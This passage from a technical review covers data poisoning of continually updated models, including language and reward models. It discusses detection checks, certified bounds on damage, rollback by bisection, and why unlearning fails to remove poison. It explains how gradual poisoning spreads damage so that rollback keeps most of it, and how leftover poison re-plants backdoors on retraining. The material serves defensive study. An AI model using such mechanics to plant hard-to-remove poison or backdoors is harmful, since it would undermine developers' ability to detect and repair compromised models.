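The check identified all ten poisoned tasks in both experiments, and it kept accuracy on CIFAR-100 close to that of an unattacked model. Without the check, accuracy improved more slowly but remained, in Hu and Duan's words, "deceptively stable", with no visible sign of an attack. This supports monitoring the updates as well as the test scores. However, the attack was crude. It added the same large number to every feature, so checking the data's average would probably have detected it too.

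They also compared two standard continual-learning methods, iCaRL and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). iCaRL stores a few old examples and trains on them alongside each new task, while EWC penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. iCaRL did better than EWC when ten tasks were poisoned, because its stored examples were clean. It did much worse when the attacker added noise to every task, because it had no penalty to limit weight changes. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect has a reason to combine the two.

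### How far the theory is from language models

The convergence proofs apply to linear regression. They assume that one fixed set of correct weights suits every task, that the attacker changes only the labels, and that noise not caused by the attacker averages zero. The analysis of limited noise adds further conditions on how the tasks relate. In this setting, unpoisoned data never change in response to the model, which is the case f = 0 in the earlier illustration.

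Hu and Duan defend the linear setting by citing theory in which very large networks behave almost linearly while their weights stay near their starting point. This may describe light fine-tuning of a pretrained model better than a long series of updates that changes its behaviour. They plan to extend the theory to large networks in future work.

The check would also need adapting for large models. Its exact form stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or roughly 10²⁰ for 7 billion weights. In their experiments on the small network, Hu and Duan used an approximation that ignores interactions between weights, which reduces the storage to a small multiple of p.

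The negative result probably applies to large models more readily than the guarantees do. If a steady push from poisoned data can overcome every choice of penalty in a model with one weight, a developer has little reason to expect a penalty alone to stop it in a model with billions.

### Certified limits on damage

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a given kind can do more than a stated amount of damage. Testing a defence against known attacks cannot provide such a proof, because a new attack may still succeed.

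Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived such limits for a developer who removes outliers and then trains a classifier once. Their bound on the worst test loss is approximately:

min over θ of [ average loss on clean data + ε · (largest loss on any item the filter accepts) ]

ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. For any given θ, an attacker does the most harm by making every poisoned item a copy of the accepted item that θ fits worst. Training then chooses the θ with the lowest total loss, so that total cannot exceed the bound for any other θ. The argument needs enough data for training loss to predict test loss, and a filter that removes little of importance from the clean data.

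The researchers certified that, with a filter centred on the true average of each class, 30% poisoned data could not raise the error above 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, or 10% for telling dogs from fish. The strongest attacks they found reached 4%. Film reviews were much harder to defend because they have many irrelevant features that an attacker can use to disguise poisoned data, and 3% poisoned data nearly doubled the error from 12% to 23%.

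Those filters used averages that an attacker could not influence. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the averages from the poisoned data instead, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. An anomaly screen that is updated along with the model has the same weakness.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, extended certificates to an attacker who sees every version of the model and adapts. Each new item is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, and the attacker may choose any item from an allowed set. The researchers pick a function V of the weights and find a number b such that, for every possible model and every allowed poisoned item:

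average V(θₜ₊₁) − V(θₜ) + damage(θₜ) ≤ b

Adding up these inequalities over many updates cancels every V except the first and last. If V stays bounded, dividing by the number of updates makes those two terms negligible. The long-run average damage therefore cannot exceed b, however the attacker adapts.

In the one-number illustration, clean data average 0, 5% of the data are poisoned, the screen rejects poison above 3, and each update moves θ a tenth of the way to the data. If the damage is θ and V is 10θ, V changes by 0.05z − θ on average, where z is the value of the attacker's item. Adding the damage leaves 0.05z, which is at most 0.15. The model settled at this same value under a fixed screen, so the certificate is as tight as possible here. If clean data followed 90% of the model's shift, a different V would give 1.03, again matching the earlier result. The paper's own certificates, however,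 assume that the clean data's distribution is fixed.

Bose and colleagues derived certificates for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They also used the certificates to choose training settings that minimise the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certified damage. On pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% poison, the three kinds of attack tested always did less damage than the certified maximum.

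Their closest test to a chatbot used HelpSteer, a public dataset of scores for the helpfulness and correctness of answers. A fixed language model turned each answer into features, and a linear reward model learned from those features. Some training settings proved far more vulnerable than others. ServiceNow, where one of the researchers works, published a summary, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, that presents protecting reward models as an important use of the method. But a linear reward model is much simpler than the ones developers normally train, and the researchers leave deep learning to future work. A limit on average damage also does not rule out a brief collapse, such as the one Pang and colleagues caused with a single update.

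For reinforcement learning on stored data, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines two guarantees. The first sets a minimum expected reward for a policy after an attack of a given size, and the second ensures that the policy's action in a particular situation stays the same. The first is useful against a general loss of performance, but if the attacker has changed what earns a reward, a high reward doesn't show that the policy is behaving as intended.

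### Finding the version to return to

If a harmful update passes every test, the developer needs an earlier version to restore. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day once it began. Storage is rarely the obstacle for smaller models. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving every version of a model updated every five hours would take about 25 terabytes a year. A model with a trillion weights would need about 3,500 terabytes, so its developer might instead keep every version for a week and one per week after that.

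When a fault appears suddenly and stays, a developer can find the update that caused it by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Eight tests are enough for 200 versions. The developer can then check the data log for what that update trained on and the lineage records for who supplied it. Influence functions can narrow the search within the update, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to unlearn poisoned data.

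A gradual attack spreads its damage over many updates, so undoing one update removes little of it. In the illustration where clean data follow the model completely, poison moves the model by 0.015 per update. If the developer notices a fault only when the shift exceeds 0.5, update 34 will appear to be the faulty one, but restoring update 33 would keep about 97% of the damage. To remove all of it, the developer has to restore a version from before the attack began, which also discards everything legitimate that the model has learned since.

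Retraining from that point requires clean data. If an attacker supplied 1,500 poisoned documents and the developer found 80% of them, 300 would remain, more than the 250 that were enough for the simple backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that retraining plants the trigger again if unidentified poison stays in the data. In a fast loop like Composer's, the logged sessions are also a poor guide to improving the restored version, because they came from the poisoned ones.

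### Removing poison without retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training items from a trained model with less computation than retraining. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, so that companies could delete personal data on request, but it could in principle remove the influence of poisoned data as well.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned item to delete, which a real developer could seldom do. Some of the attacks lowered overall accuracy, some changed the answer for particular inputs, and some planted backdoors. No method removed the effects of all the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget, and the methods that worked varied with the task.

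The researchers also devised a poison that serves purely as a test. They added random noise to some training items and kept a record of it. A model that has trained on those items is slightly sensitive to that particular noise, which they measured for each item as:

I = ( g · ξ ) / ( s · ‖g‖ )

ξ is the added noise, s is its typical size, and g is the slope of the model's loss with respect to the original, clean item. If the model has never trained on the noise, I averages zero. An average above zero after unlearning shows that a trace remains. This needs only one training run, whereas the best existing tests require hundreds of extra models for comparison.

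Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods currently offer little benefit over retraining. Later work partly agrees. *MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the developer has identified the poison, and reports that results vary greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when removing 2,500 wrongly labelled pictures, but not when removing 5,000. *Position* (2026) cites the finding of Pawelczyk and colleagues as current, and argues that removing poison is a good test of unlearning because it measures how a model behaves, not only whether it can repeat the deleted data.

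Schoepf and Foster improved a method that can help remove a backdoor when the developer has found only some of the poisoned items. The method weakens the weights most important to those items. Their version removed poison more effectively than the original and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. This makes unlearning more plausible as a quick repair while a developer prepares to retrain. Repairs to a changed objective would be harder to check, because it lacks the clear trigger that developers can test for with a backdoor. The developer would have to repeat the broad comparison with an early version of the model.

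Attackers can also slow down the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data chosen to be slow to remove, then ask the developer to delete it. The attack works because unlearning methods that come with a guarantee take longer on some items than on others. It can use up the developer's computing capacity without making the model less accurate.
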